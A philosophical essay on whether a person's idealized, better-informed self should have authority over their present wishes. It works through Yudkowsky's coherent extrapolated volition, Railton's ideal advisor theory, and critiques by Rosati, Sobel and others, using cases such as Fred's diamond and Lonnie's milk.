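# Whether to trust what a wiser version of you would want when you want something else

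## What it means to extrapolate a preference

Extrapolating a preference means working out what a person would want if they knew more, thought more clearly or had improved in some other stated way. Philosophers turned to the idea because people often want things that do them no good. Henry Sidgwick discussed it in *The Methods of Ethics*, and John Rawls and others later based accounts of a person's good on it. Doctors use it without any theory when they give an unconscious patient a transfusion because they believe the patient would have agreed. Relying on it becomes difficult when the person is awake, can speak and wants something else.

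*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about the goals of a very powerful AI, begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would fulfill his request but hardly help him. Yudkowsky gives several explanations. Fred will be disappointed when he opens A. He will later wish he had chosen B. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because of a guess. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. These explanations all favor box B in Fred's case, but they can conflict in other cases. A person can be content with a result he would have refused had he understood it, and can regret getting the very thing he was after.

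The entry on extrapolated volition at LessWrong, an online forum, gives a more everyday example. A friend asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, but there is lemonade, so you bring that because you think your friend would ask for it if they knew what was there. Fred's helper needed to know only where the diamond was, but you also need to understand your friend's mind. If the juice was for a cake, or if your friend can't stand lemonade, they would not want the lemonade even if they knew there was no juice, and you should come back with nothing.

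A *present preference* is what a person wants now, with their current knowledge and character. An *extrapolated preference* is what that person would want after a specified set of improvements. The set of improvements is the *idealization procedure*, and the *idealized self* is the imagined version of the person who has undergone it. Nobody has an extrapolated preference until somebody specifies a procedure. Yudkowsky remarks that one could use the word "extrapolation" for a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from its waving leaves. Most philosophers choose improvements such as full information, time to reflect and freedom from pressure. But Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that favouring this list is itself a preference about preferences (a *meta-preference*), and that some people feel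 their true wishes emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. *Indeterminacy* occurs when equally good procedures give the same person different extrapolated preferences.

The other distinction is between an *instrumental preference*, which is a wish for something as a means to something else, and a *terminal preference*, which is a wish for something for its own sake. (Philosophers also call terminal preferences intrinsic or basic.) Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she plans to ski there. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip, so it does her no good. The distinction is not always so clear. A father may want to see top marks on his son's school report only for what they will lead to, and still seem better off on the day the report arrives. Fred's case is clear because his wish for box A is instrumental,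 and correcting it doesn't change his wish for the diamond.

### What makes the two wishes diverge

Fred's case leaves little to argue about because his idealized self differs from him only in having more accurate factual beliefs. Idealization procedures usually correct much more than factual beliefs, and the reasons for trusting the result depend on what they correct.

The simplest reason a wiser version of you might want something different is a *corrected fact*. For example, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy, so he takes Doggo to the park. But Doggo is really a simple robot and feels nothing. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. He wanted to bring happiness to a creature capable of it, and taking Doggo to the park could not do that. He made a mistake about means, like someone who drinks petrol believing it is gin.

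Learning the facts can change what someone wants for its own sake, not only what they want as a means. Heathwood imagines craving a slice of cherry pie, for its own sake, after unknowingly developing a severe cherry allergy. The usual response is that the informed self would not want the pie. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues that we can explain why satisfying such a desire would be bad without appealing to an informed self. In that paper, a thirsty man wants to drink from a polluted river. Drinking is good for him in itself, because he wants it, but bad for him on the whole, because the resulting sickness will frustrate many of his other desires. Comparing his life if he drinks with his life if he doesn't shows this, even if we count only his actual desires. If Heathwood is right, a large share of the cases that seem to require extrapolation do not, and the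 argument for using an idealized self has to rest on harder cases.

*Vivid acquaintance* is a harder case. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano with the money. If he pictured those lives vividly, he would give it away. He lacks no fact that one could write down, but one can still treat what he lacks as information. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) counts what an experience would be like among the facts a person can get right or wrong. Someone who has never wanted pineapple, but would love the taste, is missing a fact of this kind. This account fits the pineapple case well but Denny's less well, because he could also picture the piano vividly, including the evenings at it and the sound in the room. A procedure that made him dwell on only one of the two pictures would determine his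 answer.

*Self-knowledge* changes wishes in another way. Betty feels passionately about a cause because she wants to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in. If she knew this, she would reject the cause. A similar example on LessWrong is a man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes. He believes he does it out of goodness, but he would change his mind if he saw how much of the campaign was bitterness towards people who wear them. Like Alfred, Betty would learn a fact, but hers is about herself rather than the cause, which may still be excellent and do everything she thought it did. To reject it, she also needs a preference about which motives she is willing to act on. Another woman who learned the same thing about herself might not mind and continue to support the cause.

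Adding *stronger will* can change a person's preference even when none of his beliefs are false. Heathwood gives the example of a man who knows he ought to see the dentist but doesn't want to go. With more willpower, he would go. Adding willpower favors one of his wishes over another, and most of us are happy with which one it favors.

*Resolved inconsistency* also involves taking sides, though this is easier to miss, because consistency sounds like a neutral requirement. Suppose someone prefers the lake to the mountains, the mountains to the city, and the city to the lake. Such a person will pay a little for each swap and end up with the original holiday and less money. Reflection would presumably break the circle. But reversing any one of the three preferences is enough to break it, and each reversal gives a different favourite:

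- Reverse the preference for the city over the lake, and the lake comes first.
- Reverse the preference for the lake over the mountains, and the mountains come first.
- Reverse the preference for the mountains over the city, and the city comes first.

Consistency rules out the circle and has no bearing on which of these rankings should replace it.

Harriet feels a sadistic desire for a co-worker to fail and suffer, and she wishes she did not feel it. She isn't mistaken about means, since she knows what she wants and may know very well how to get it. Nearly everyone would build an idealized Harriet without the malice. One reason is that malice is bad, but we can't appeal to that judgment if Harriet's own idealized wishes are supposed to settle what is valuable for her. The other reason is that she disowns the desire, but then we have to explain why her wish to be rid of it should override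 the desire itself. Franklin and colleagues sensibly caution that a weak meta-preference (a preference about one's own preferences) should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

Extrapolation can also change a person's *terminal preferences*, the things they want for their own sake. In a short working note on changes of value, Brewer distinguishes such changes from corrected beliefs and from conceptual clarification, in which someone learns that they were confused about what counts as an instance of something they care about. Brewer suggests that changes in first-order values are probably very rare, but this is a guess, and the cases are hard to classify. LessWrong gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family but could be dissuaded by a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. If he wanted revenge to keep his own family safe, the talk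 would correct his mistake about how to protect them. If he simply wanted the Capulets to suffer, it would change what he wants for its own sake, though not necessarily for the better.

So an argument that works for Alfred may not work for Harriet or for the man with the grudge. In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Robert Noggle (1999) notes how easily one moves from the first case to the others. He starts with a person who wants a wrench only because he wrongly believes it will do the job, and who gains nothing by getting it. It seems we must set such desires aside. But desires can be mistaken in other ways, and a theory that corrects for false beliefs comes under pressure to correct for those too.

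Yudkowsky measures divergence on a different scale, which he calls distance. At short distance, you would readily agree with the extrapolated preference once it was explained. At medium distance, you would need long education and argument before it became obvious. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. He again uses Fred as an example, this time as a hunter-gatherer who must say what the code of a safe AI should look like. Fred would need years of schooling, different possible versions of the schooled Fred would probably write different code, and today's Fred probably wouldn't recognize any of it. Distance is useful for measuring how far a helper has gone beyond anything the person could confirm, but it is a poor measure of error, because an ordinary technical fact can take years to explain and a corrupting idea can be explained quickly.

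### Three questions about an extrapolated preference

Suppose that somebody has settled on a procedure and knows what it yields for you. It conflicts with what you want. Three things are still open:

1. Does the extrapolated preference fix what is good for you?
2. Is it only evidence of what is good for you?
3. May anyone act on it against your present preference?

*Idealizing subjectivism* is the view that things are valuable for you because your idealized self would value them. Your idealized self therefore cannot be wrong about your good, any more than you can be wrong about which ice cream you like best once you have tasted them all properly. But James Griffin, quoted by Heathwood, observed that giving him caviar now would do him no favour, even if a better-educated Griffin might enjoy it. To account for tastes you haven't acquired, *ideal advisor theory*, defended by Peter Railton among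 others, says that what is good for you is what your idealized self would want you, as you are, to want or do.

On one view, an extrapolated preference is only evidence of what is good for you. Your good is independent of that preference, and a well-informed version of you is well placed to see it. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares the question "What would Jesus do?" A believer can treat the answer as conclusive evidence of what to do without thinking that Jesus's doing it is what makes it right. Enoch had argued earlier that idealizing makes sense only on this view, and Sobel reports the argument, which uses the analogy of a watch. You change the battery because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, you would have no reason to repair it. Sobel replies that an idealized self needs to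 see clearly what the options are like, and that these facts involve no prior verdict on which option is good. A tasting panel can cleanse your palate and vary the order of the ice creams without having decided which flavour you ought to prefer. The reply is convincing for flavours, and for much else that people want because they have a false picture of it. It is less convincing for Harriet, who may already have an accurate forecast of her co-worker's misery.

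The dispute matters to the theory of value, but neither position settles how to act. Yudkowsky lists things a helper could do for Fred, including advising him to ask for box B, opening both boxes so he can look, handing him B, burning box A with a flamethrower, and quietly moving the diamond into A. All of these respond to the same extrapolated preference, but they differ in what they leave for Fred to decide.

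The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes a capable adult who refuses a safe and beneficial operation that would prevent a moderate disability. He refuses because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact, and there is no time to correct him. His informed self would want the operation, which either makes it good for him or is excellent evidence that it is, depending on whether extrapolated preferences determine a person's good or are only evidence of it. Current medical practice still forbids the staff to strap him to the bed and operate. That would be *overriding*, which means acting on a person's extrapolated preference against the preference they express now. It would also be *paternalism*, since the staff would be doing it for his own good. Some philosophers have defended force in cases of roughly this kind, but they do not argue from the patient's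 good alone. Joel Feinberg, for instance, adds that the state has a right to prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, which is a claim about who may interfere. The analogy of a rival who is better than you raises the same question of entitlement, because you can admit that the rival is better and still ask what entitles the rival to your place.

Yudkowsky and Enoch explain the gap differently. Yudkowsky is interested in extrapolation, but he holds that among friends an informed "I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are unreliable at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of meddling in other people's lives for their own good. These reasons would not apply to a helper without those faults. Enoch describes a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, refuses to pass him the salt even after he insists. He might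 have decided differently under other conditions, but he holds that this is irrelevant because the decision is his and he has made it. His objection would apply even if his daughter were right about the salt and had never meddled before.

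## The case for trusting the better-informed self

The philosophers who recommend trusting an idealized self are more interested in whether Enoch's daughter was right about the salt than in whose decision it was. They think a person's own wishes, once corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning, determine what is good for that person. This view is attractive because it lets us say that people make mistakes about their own good without appointing somebody else to tell them what it is.

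In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author trace the idea to 1874, when Sidgwick considered whether a man's future good might be what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course of action open to him. Rawls added in 1971 that the man should also understand what it would be like to carry out each plan.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test for single desires. He held that a desire is rational if it survives repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant information at the moments when that information could make a difference. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Nobody may coax or scold you during it, because only the information is supposed to change the desire. Someone who has avoided dogs since one bit him at the age of four might lose the aversion by dwelling often enough on how rarely dogs bite. If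 the aversion remained even then, Brandt would count it as rational.

The economist John Harsanyi similarly distinguished the preferences people show from their "true" preferences. As crazy88 and the co-author quote him, true preferences are those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful reasoning and a state of mind suited to rational choice. Harsanyi needed the distinction to decide which preferences a utilitarian should add up. He thought that only a person's own preferences could settle what was good for that person, but he didn't think society had the same duty to satisfy a foolish wish as a sensible one, so he counted true preferences in the social total. He excluded malice and envy on moral grounds, while granting that they might be among someone's true preferences. Harriet's wish to see her co-worker suffer would therefore not count, even if she would still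 have it when better informed.

### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, gave the view a formula. Call the actual person A. Give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and remove any flaw in his reasoning from ends to means. He has now become A+. Railton's formula is roughly this:

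*X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's actual position.*

Lonnie is traveling abroad and feels miserable. He craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar and he wants to settle his stomach. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travelers often can't tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus, a better-informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unappetizing Lonnie finds clear fluids and what will happen if Lonnie goes without them. Given all this, Lonnie-Plus would want to want clear fluids rather than milk if he were in Lonnie's place. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie, although he doesn't want them.

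Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and the available drinks make clear fluids good for him. The wishes of Lonnie-Plus respond to those facts and don't make the fluids good, though the formula could be read that way. Railton compares a sample of uranium that has an objective chance of one in five of decaying at a certain rate. Somebody who knew all the relevant physics would put the probability at one in five because that is the objective chance. This brings Railton close to the view that an extrapolated preference is only evidence of a person's good, but he still picks out the relevant facts as the ones A+ would go by. He hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs would let us drop the imaginary person altogether.

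Lonnie's mistake, like Fred's, is largely about means, since he wants the milk partly to feel better. Railton means the formula to cover what is good for people in itself as well, and he accepts the uncomfortable consequence that cruel or philistine pursuits may be part of some people's good because of how those people are constituted. He would rather call such pursuits morally or aesthetically bad than assume that nobody could flourish by them. So Harriet can't rely on A+ to remove her malice either. Railton gives A+ authority only over what is good for A, and *Facts and values* (1986, reprinted in 2003) sets moral value aside in the same way. In that paper he also explains why he looks to the person's own idealized wishes, because an idea of someone's good would be alienated if that good didn't appeal to him at all even when he was rational and aware.

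### Advice and example

A+ presumably wants things for himself too, but Railton deliberately sets those wants aside. A squash player in Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) shows why. He is losing so humiliatingly that he wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Michael Smith, whose book *The Moral Problem* (1994) defends a view related to Railton's, later adapted the example, and Tubert's *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons* (2016) works through the result. A fully rational version of the player would walk over and shake hands. If the actual player should copy him, then the actual player has a reason to walk over too. But the actual player is so angry that he will swing the racquet once he is close enough to shake hands. A rational self advising him would know that, and would want him to leave the court and calm down.

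Overton (1996), reviewing an article by Smith, says that you ask your better self what he would do if he were you, instead of what you would do if you were him.

The squash player is an easy case for trusting the idealized self. Watson introduced him to show that people can desire things they do not value at all. The player sees no merit in the blow, not even merit that other considerations outweigh, so when his idealized self tells him to leave, it agrees with a judgment he already holds. But an idealized self can also disagree with a person's considered judgment. Watson also imagines a man who thinks that his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and gives them no weight in deciding how to live. With better information, this man might well conclude that the devil has nothing to do with them, and his idealized self would then favor the inclinations over his considered judgment. Trusting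 the better-informed self is therefore a different policy from trusting one's present values over one's urges, even though the squash player would leave under either policy.

Treating the better-informed self as an adviser also answers an objection about films. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an online post criticizing Yudkowsky, observes that you wouldn't watch a film you already knew. If full information removes the wish to see films, and much of our curiosity with it, then a fully informed self's wishes seem a poor guide for people who still have things to learn. A commenter replied that the idealized self has to say what the less informed self should want, and that you can recommend a film without wanting to watch it again. crazy88 and the co-author make the same point with session times, which you have good reason to look up but your fully informed self already knows.

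Railton anticipated this difficulty in a footnote. A+ wants no more information for himself, because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to want it. Philosophers call the underlying mistake the *conditional fallacy*. It occurs when we try to say what is true of a person by asking what would be true if he were ideal, but becoming ideal would change the thing we asked about. We have reasons to learn, rest and avoid temptation because we aren't ideal, and we lose sight of them if we only copy someone who is. Railton's reply doesn't answer another objection in the post, that learning changes what people want for its own sake. Asking A+ for advice takes A's ignorance into account, but it can't guarantee that A+ still cares about the things A cares about.

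A wiser version of you may want you to have something it would not choose for itself. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) imagines someone who wants only to have as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. An apple would give him more pleasure in the long run than a chocolate, so his ideal self would eat the apple. But the actual man finds the chocolate so tempting that he could resist it only through painful self-control, such as pinching himself. Whether he should eat the apple depends on how much resisting would hurt. If the pain would outweigh the extra pleasure from the apple, his ideal self will want him to have the chocolate.

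Much therefore depends on which facts about A the advisor takes as given. If A+ had to accept every present wish, he couldn't correct any of them, and would have to endorse Lonnie's wish for milk. But if he accepted none, it would be hard to see why his advice was advice for Lonnie. Tubert proposes dividing wishes by whether they rest on other wishes through reasoning. Suppose you want to take the number 5 bus because you want to go to the beach and believe the bus goes there. If it doesn't, the wish for the bus has lost its support, and the advisor may disregard it. Your wish for a day at the beach may not rest on any other wish, since you may simply have woken up with it. In that case, Tubert holds, the advisor must treat it as part of your circumstances, along with your abilities.

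Lonnie's case does well on this test. Lonnie-Plus can disregard his wish for milk, which rests partly on a false belief about what will settle his stomach, but has to respect his longing for something familiar, which doesn't seem to rest on anything else. Later in Railton's story, Lonnie finds a shop selling 7-Up, which is both clear and familiar, and an advisor of Tubert's kind could hardly have recommended anything better.

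Tubert's restriction also answers an objection by Robert Johnson, who argued that advice loses its connection to motivation. The angry player doesn't want to leave the court and the calm one doesn't need to, so the reason to leave seems to move nobody. Tubert replies that an advisor must recommend something the actual person could do, on grounds he could recognize and respond to. We may wish a friend could fly to work, but we don't advise it. If Tubert is right, the preferences that Yudkowsky places at long distance, which you would find incomprehensible, may give you no reason to act, however well-informed the self that has them.

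The drawback of the restriction is that the advisor can say little against a wish that doesn't depend on any other wish. If Harriet wants her co-worker to suffer, for no further reason, Tubert's advisor has to start from that wish, though Harriet's other wishes may still count against acting on it.

### The argument from hindsight

Railton's reason for taking A+'s advice, which he states only briefly, is that we already do something similar with our past wishes. You have wanted things, learned more about them and wished you had never pursued them. You then thought that your earlier wish had been a poor guide to your own good because you hadn't known enough, not merely that your tastes had changed. You still have large gaps in your knowledge, so you should expect some of your present wishes to be mistaken in the same way. You should also expect someone who already knew what you have yet to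 learn to be able to tell you which. A+ is that person, a version of you who has finished learning. To accept your own hindsight but dismiss A+ altogether, you would have to believe that you have nothing left to learn about what you want.

Railton observes that when you wonder whether something you want is really good for you, you usually suspect that you know too little or that some striking feature of it has carried you away. If you learned that a fully informed, clear-thinking version of you would still want you to want it, you would worry less. If you learned the opposite, you would worry more and feel that something counted against acting on the desire. Railton concedes that logic may not require this response, that it may be "merely psychological", and that the desire might persist. On his account, the better-informed self's wishes have authority in the sense that almost anyone who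 asks whether a desire is good for them would care about those wishes.

Railton partly answers the objection that hindsight proves very little because the later self is judging its own work. In many cases, what happens to the person also provides evidence. In his story, Lonnie first gives in and drinks the milk, and soon feels much worse. Then he buys 7-Up, drinks several bottles and wakes the next morning feeling better. After a few such trips he comes to want clear fluids when he is ill, perhaps without ever understanding why. Railton compares him with Tad, a traveler in the same condition who wants clear fluids from the start and feels better while Lonnie is still miserable. We explain the difference by saying that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's did. Tad's merely believing that they matched would not explain it, because Lonnie could have believed the same of the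 milk and it would have made him just as sick.

Railton calls this process of learning by satisfaction and disappointment the *wants/interests mechanism*. He argues that creatures moved mainly by wants could not have lasted long unless experience tended to bring those wants into line with their needs. But he acknowledges that people's wants can differ from their interests by any amount at a given time, that culture can teach them wants that harm them, and that it is "hardly infrequent" for someone to live a normal life without recognizing some of his most fundamental interests. These limits help the case for A+ more than they harm it, because if experience corrected us quickly and completely, we would hardly need to ask what we would want with more information.

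The mechanism gives less support in cases further removed from bodily needs. Railton mentions an undergraduate who thinks himself cut out for mathematics, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer philosophy, which suits him better. The student seems to have learned something that was already true. Railton also mentions a worker, newly promoted from the shop floor, who finds himself less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. Railton counts this as another case of wants adjusting to interests, here the interests that come with a social role. But the worker's old view of how managers should behave needn't have rested on any ignorance, since his wishes changed with his position. If he now calls the old view naive, that is weak evidence that it was, and the same is true wherever our hindsight reflects a change of situation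 instead of a discovery.

The argument also has to extend from ordinary learning to *full* information, which nobody has experienced. Railton suggests going by small steps. We can say fairly confidently what Lonnie would want if he learned the effects of milk. A large change in belief is a series of small ones, so perhaps we can keep going until we reach A+. This works only if the order in which the person learns things doesn't affect the result, which Railton admits is a big "if". If the order does matter, the result is indeterminate. Railton also warns that giving someone so much information might disturb the desires we hoped to find out about, and Connie Rosati and Sobel have since argued much more forcefully that a self so altered might be unable to judge for the original. The hindsight argument is strongest for modest corrections of the kind people have actually experienced and been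 glad of.

### Criticizing what a person wants for its own sake

In *Ethics and the A Priori*, Smith starts from Bernard Williams's view that you have a reason to do something when doing it accords with certain of your idealized desires. In *The Moral Problem*, he asked what would make those desires immune to reasoned criticism. Knowledge and vivid imagination were part of his answer, but he added that the desires should also form a unified whole. Suppose you want your own children to be fed, and your neighbor's, and those of a friend abroad. You might make better sense of these wishes by adding a general wish that no child go hungry, which would then create new particular wishes and perhaps drive out others. In a passage Overton quotes, Smith says the new set of desires will seem "not just different from the old, but better; more rational". If so, the idealized self not only knows more than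 you but also has desires that you could come to see as improvements on yours by a standard you already use.

Overton isn't persuaded that reason requires us to make our desires more unified. One set of desires may be more unified than another without anyone being obliged to adopt it, and many other sets might do equally well. He also asks why he should care about systematically justifying all his desires, since some may be arbitrary and no worse for it. This second objection is plausible for a fondness for squash or beer, but less so for wishes that affect other people, where we expect someone to have a reason for treating similar cases differently.

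Smith's most ambitious claim was that every possible being whose desires were immune to criticism would converge on the same desires about what is desirable in itself. He proposed this because desires can be perfectly unified and still be accidents of upbringing. If he had been able to show it, disagreeing with your idealized self would have been like disagreeing with reason. Thirty years later Smith concedes that the argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who examine each other's premises with care and reach opposite moral views, one utilitarian and one not. To say which of them reasoned ideally, we would have to know whose premises deserved belief, but we were supposed to learn that from the agreement of ideal reasoners.

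Smith now tries to derive a smaller convergence from the idea of an agent. Agents, like parasites, can be better or worse of their kind. The best ones reliably do what they have most reason to do, and an agent is less reliable if his own later wishes, or other people, may get in the way. Smith concludes that in a world of ideal agents, all of them would want everyone to be able to learn and to get what they want, and would want not to interfere with anyone's use of that ability, though their other wishes may differ. He defers the argument that this is the best conception of an ideal agent, and one can doubt that a person is worse *as an agent* for not caring about the projects of strangers. If Smith is right, though, Harriet's idealized self would at least have a standing wish that conflicted with her malice, which neither Railton nor Harsanyi could guarantee.

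### The pill that makes you want to kill

Yudkowsky argues on LessWrong that when you ask what is right, you are asking what answer your present way of deciding would give if it were extrapolated toward more knowledge, more time for argument and better self-understanding. The extrapolation starts from what you value now and takes in arguments that might change your mind about those values. It also includes your own standards for telling a valid argument from something that merely changes your mind, such as a spinning pattern of pixels that scrambles your brain.

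One objection is that if what is right depends on what you would want, a pill that made you want to kill people would make killing right. Yudkowsky replies that the pill would change what you want but not what is right. By "right" you mean the result of extrapolating the mind you have now, and you still mean that when you imagine yourself after the pill. The imagined self wants to do something other than what is right. LessWrong compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. If there are six, a pill that made you count seven would not add another.

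Nobody can run the whole extrapolation, so you remain uncertain about its result and go on weighing arguments as before. But any trustworthy report of the result would be information about what is right. In an example from LessWrong, you learn from a reliable machine that after enough thought you would not want to eat cows. For Yudkowsky, this bears directly on whether eating cows is right, not only on whether you would be happier without them. He thus claims more for the idealized self than Railton does. On Railton's account, a pill could presumably change what is good for the person who took it by changing his constitution, and Railton would have to object to the killing on moral grounds.

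The reply works well against an imagined pill, but less well if you took one yesterday. Your word "right" would then refer to the extrapolation of the mind you have today, and you could object to the antidote just as other people object to the pill. Learning where the wish to kill came from might lead you to reject it, as Betty would reject her cause, but Betty's rejection depends on a preference about which motives to act on, and a thorough pill would have altered yours. So the reply protects the present self's standards without showing that they are good. It is also in some tension with the argument from hindsight, which supported distrusting the present self. The two are consistent only if we distrust our present wishes but still trust our present sense of what would count as correcting them.

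### What the authority covers

Railton's formula defines what is good for Lonnie, but in setting it out, Railton doesn't say whether a friend may pour the milk away. He comes closest when he predicts that, other things being equal, people will judge their own interests better than third parties do. He doesn't claim to have established this, but if it holds, it counts against anyone who claims to speak for the imaginary Lonnie-Plus, since that person, like the friend, is a third party. Tubert doesn't discuss overriding people's choices either, and her advisor only advises. Harsanyi comes closer to policy, because a planner who maximized true preferences would sometimes go against what people said they wanted, but his definition doesn't specify who may decide what those preferences are.

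According to crazy88 and the co-author, a definition of a person's good has to be right in every case, while a method of finding evidence of that good can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. This makes the method easier to defend, but its mistakes matter much more once somebody acts on the results against the person's will.

In Yudkowsky's theory of "right", considered separately from his proposal for AI, the extrapolation that determines what "right" means is different for each person. Oddly, this means that if a friend wonders whether it would be right to override you, the answer depends on the friend's extrapolated preferences about how to treat people, and yours matter only as far as the friend's idealized self would care about them.

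Of these writers, only Smith gives an account of the ideal that bears directly on interference. His ideal agents want not to interfere with other people, though they must balance this against their wish that everyone be able to get what they want. An idealized self of this kind would therefore have a reason to oppose someone forcing its advice on you. It is less clear how strong that reason is in Lonnie's case, because Smith's ideal agents are concerned with what people want for its own sake, and Lonnie wants the milk partly because he thinks it will make him feel better.

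## The case against giving that self authority

Lonnie-Plus is easy to trust because his advice depends on a few facts about milk and dehydration. But under Railton's formula, he also has complete knowledge and unlimited imagination, and someone with those might differ from Lonnie in many other ways. Critics ask what such a person would be like and whether one could exist.

### An advisor with other concerns

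In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), Connie Rosati argues that you may have no reason to care what your fully informed self wants. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the article, presents an argument that comes to this:

1. Something is good for you only if it connects with what you care about.
2. To understand all your options fully, an advisor would need feelings that you may lack, and because of those feelings the advisor may care about things that you don't.
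3. You may not care what such an advisor cares about.
4. So your fully informed self may want something for you that isn't good for you.

A woman might freely point out her friends' faults. A wiser version of her would have to know how this feels to the friends, which requires empathy, and a version with empathy would probably want her to be kinder. But if she has no empathy herself, she may not care about that advice. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her loves it.

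Defenders of the idealized self can hardly reject the opening premise, because many of them started from it. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes it as the intuition behind all theories that base a person's good on desire, that the ends by which we judge her life must not be completely alien to her own. But the premise doesn't specify when a thing has to appeal to you. Railton required only that it appeal to you when you are rational and aware, and an idealized self can meet that condition. Rosati requires that it appeal to you under what she calls ordinary optimal conditions, meaning that you are free of emotional distress and know the information available to you. She therefore lets people correct their present preferences, but only in ways that they would accept as corrections under those conditions.

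The comparison with chocolate is weaker than it looks, because the advisor learns what the friends feel through empathy but learns nothing from a craving for chocolate. Like Lonnie, the blunt woman is missing a fact, in her case one about her own conduct. But she could answer that she already knows her friends are hurt and doesn't mind. Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors wanted for them, and people surely differ.

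Rosati also objects that the theory identifies you with your current motives, and so can't help you decide what kind of person to be. You may have an ideal that conflicts with those motives. Beaulieu (1997) replies that your ideals are among your motives. If the blunt woman sometimes wishes she were gentler, her advisor's recommendation appeals to a motive she already has. This reply doesn't help if she has never wished to be gentler.

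The gap between person and advisor widens if we take "full information" literally. No human brain could hold all the facts, so imagine giving a man called Joe enough memory and computing power that his brain is the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows the original Joe the world he would like to create, where patterns of light bounce between tiny mirrored machines and compute something for which Joe has no concept. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness, and compares it to abstract jazz. When Joe asks whether it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no. Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a dreadful mistake.

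Joe would agree if he went through the same process, but he would also agree after a thorough brainwashing. Denying that galaxy Joe is really Joe doesn't help much either. An idealizing subjectivist can reply that galaxy Joe's wishes count because he developed from Joe's psychology, whether or not he is the same person. But when we decide whether to put down an old dog, we don't ask what the dog would want if its brain grew to the size of a galaxy. If humans differ from animals in this respect, a subjectivist should be able to say why.

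The best reply is to require the advisor to know less. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about your options. If it means everything you are capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the result. Tubert's restriction, that an advisor must appeal to grounds you could recognize, has much the same effect, and it allows Joe to create his puppies. But a limited advisor can still be wrong because they lack a fact, which is the fault that idealization was meant to remove.

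### Lives that one mind can't compare

Rosati also argues that a fully informed advisor may be impossible. Your tastes stay the same whether you choose licorice or peach ice cream, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate one of these lives only if they are already a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine the advisor leads to vexing problems, not that the advisor is impossible.

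Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach "unworkable". His later article groups this paper with Rosati's, with one by Don Loeb, and with David Velleman's 1988 discussion of Brandt's definition of "good". All four philosophers doubted that anyone could have an accurate forecast of every life open to a person. Sobel's version goes roughly like this:

1. To rank your possible lives, your idealized self must know what each would be like for you.
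2. You can know what some lives are like only by living them.
3. Living one life can make you unable to experience another as you would have experienced it without the first.
4. So no single self can know all your possible lives well enough to rank them.

Suppose your idealized self tries to live the lives you might have led, one after another. Sobel's example is first kisses. Your first kiss might have been with any of many people, but someone who has already had several of those kisses can't find out what the next would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

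The obvious repair is to give your idealized self amnesia, so that it lives one life, forgets it, lives the next just as innocently, and recovers all the memories at the end. Sobel finds two problems with this, according to crazy88 and the co-author. First, remembering a life isn't the same as living it. Years in a monastery might have felt full at the time but seem narrow to someone who has just recovered the memory of forty noisier lives. Second, the procedure might drive the self insane. We could insist on a self that stays sane, but perhaps nobody who stayed sane through it would be enough like you to set the standard for your good.

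Anton Tupa rejects the second premise. According to gwern, who summarizes the debate in *Against utilitarianism*, Tupa thinks an advisor could assess a life from facts one can state, without taking the point of view of the person living it. He doubts that knowing what something is like tells you anything important about its value. This would answer the example of the first kisses, but many subjectivists can't accept it without giving up their own arguments about the pineapple and Denny's piano, which treat what an experience is like as important information.

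Loeb worries that learning enough would take lifetimes. Gwern thinks that beings like us have this problem but a sufficiently powerful agent wouldn't. That may be true, but such an agent sounds a lot like galaxy Joe. Keeping the advisor human helps Joe recognize its concerns but makes it less able to compare all his possible lives, and making it more powerful does the reverse.

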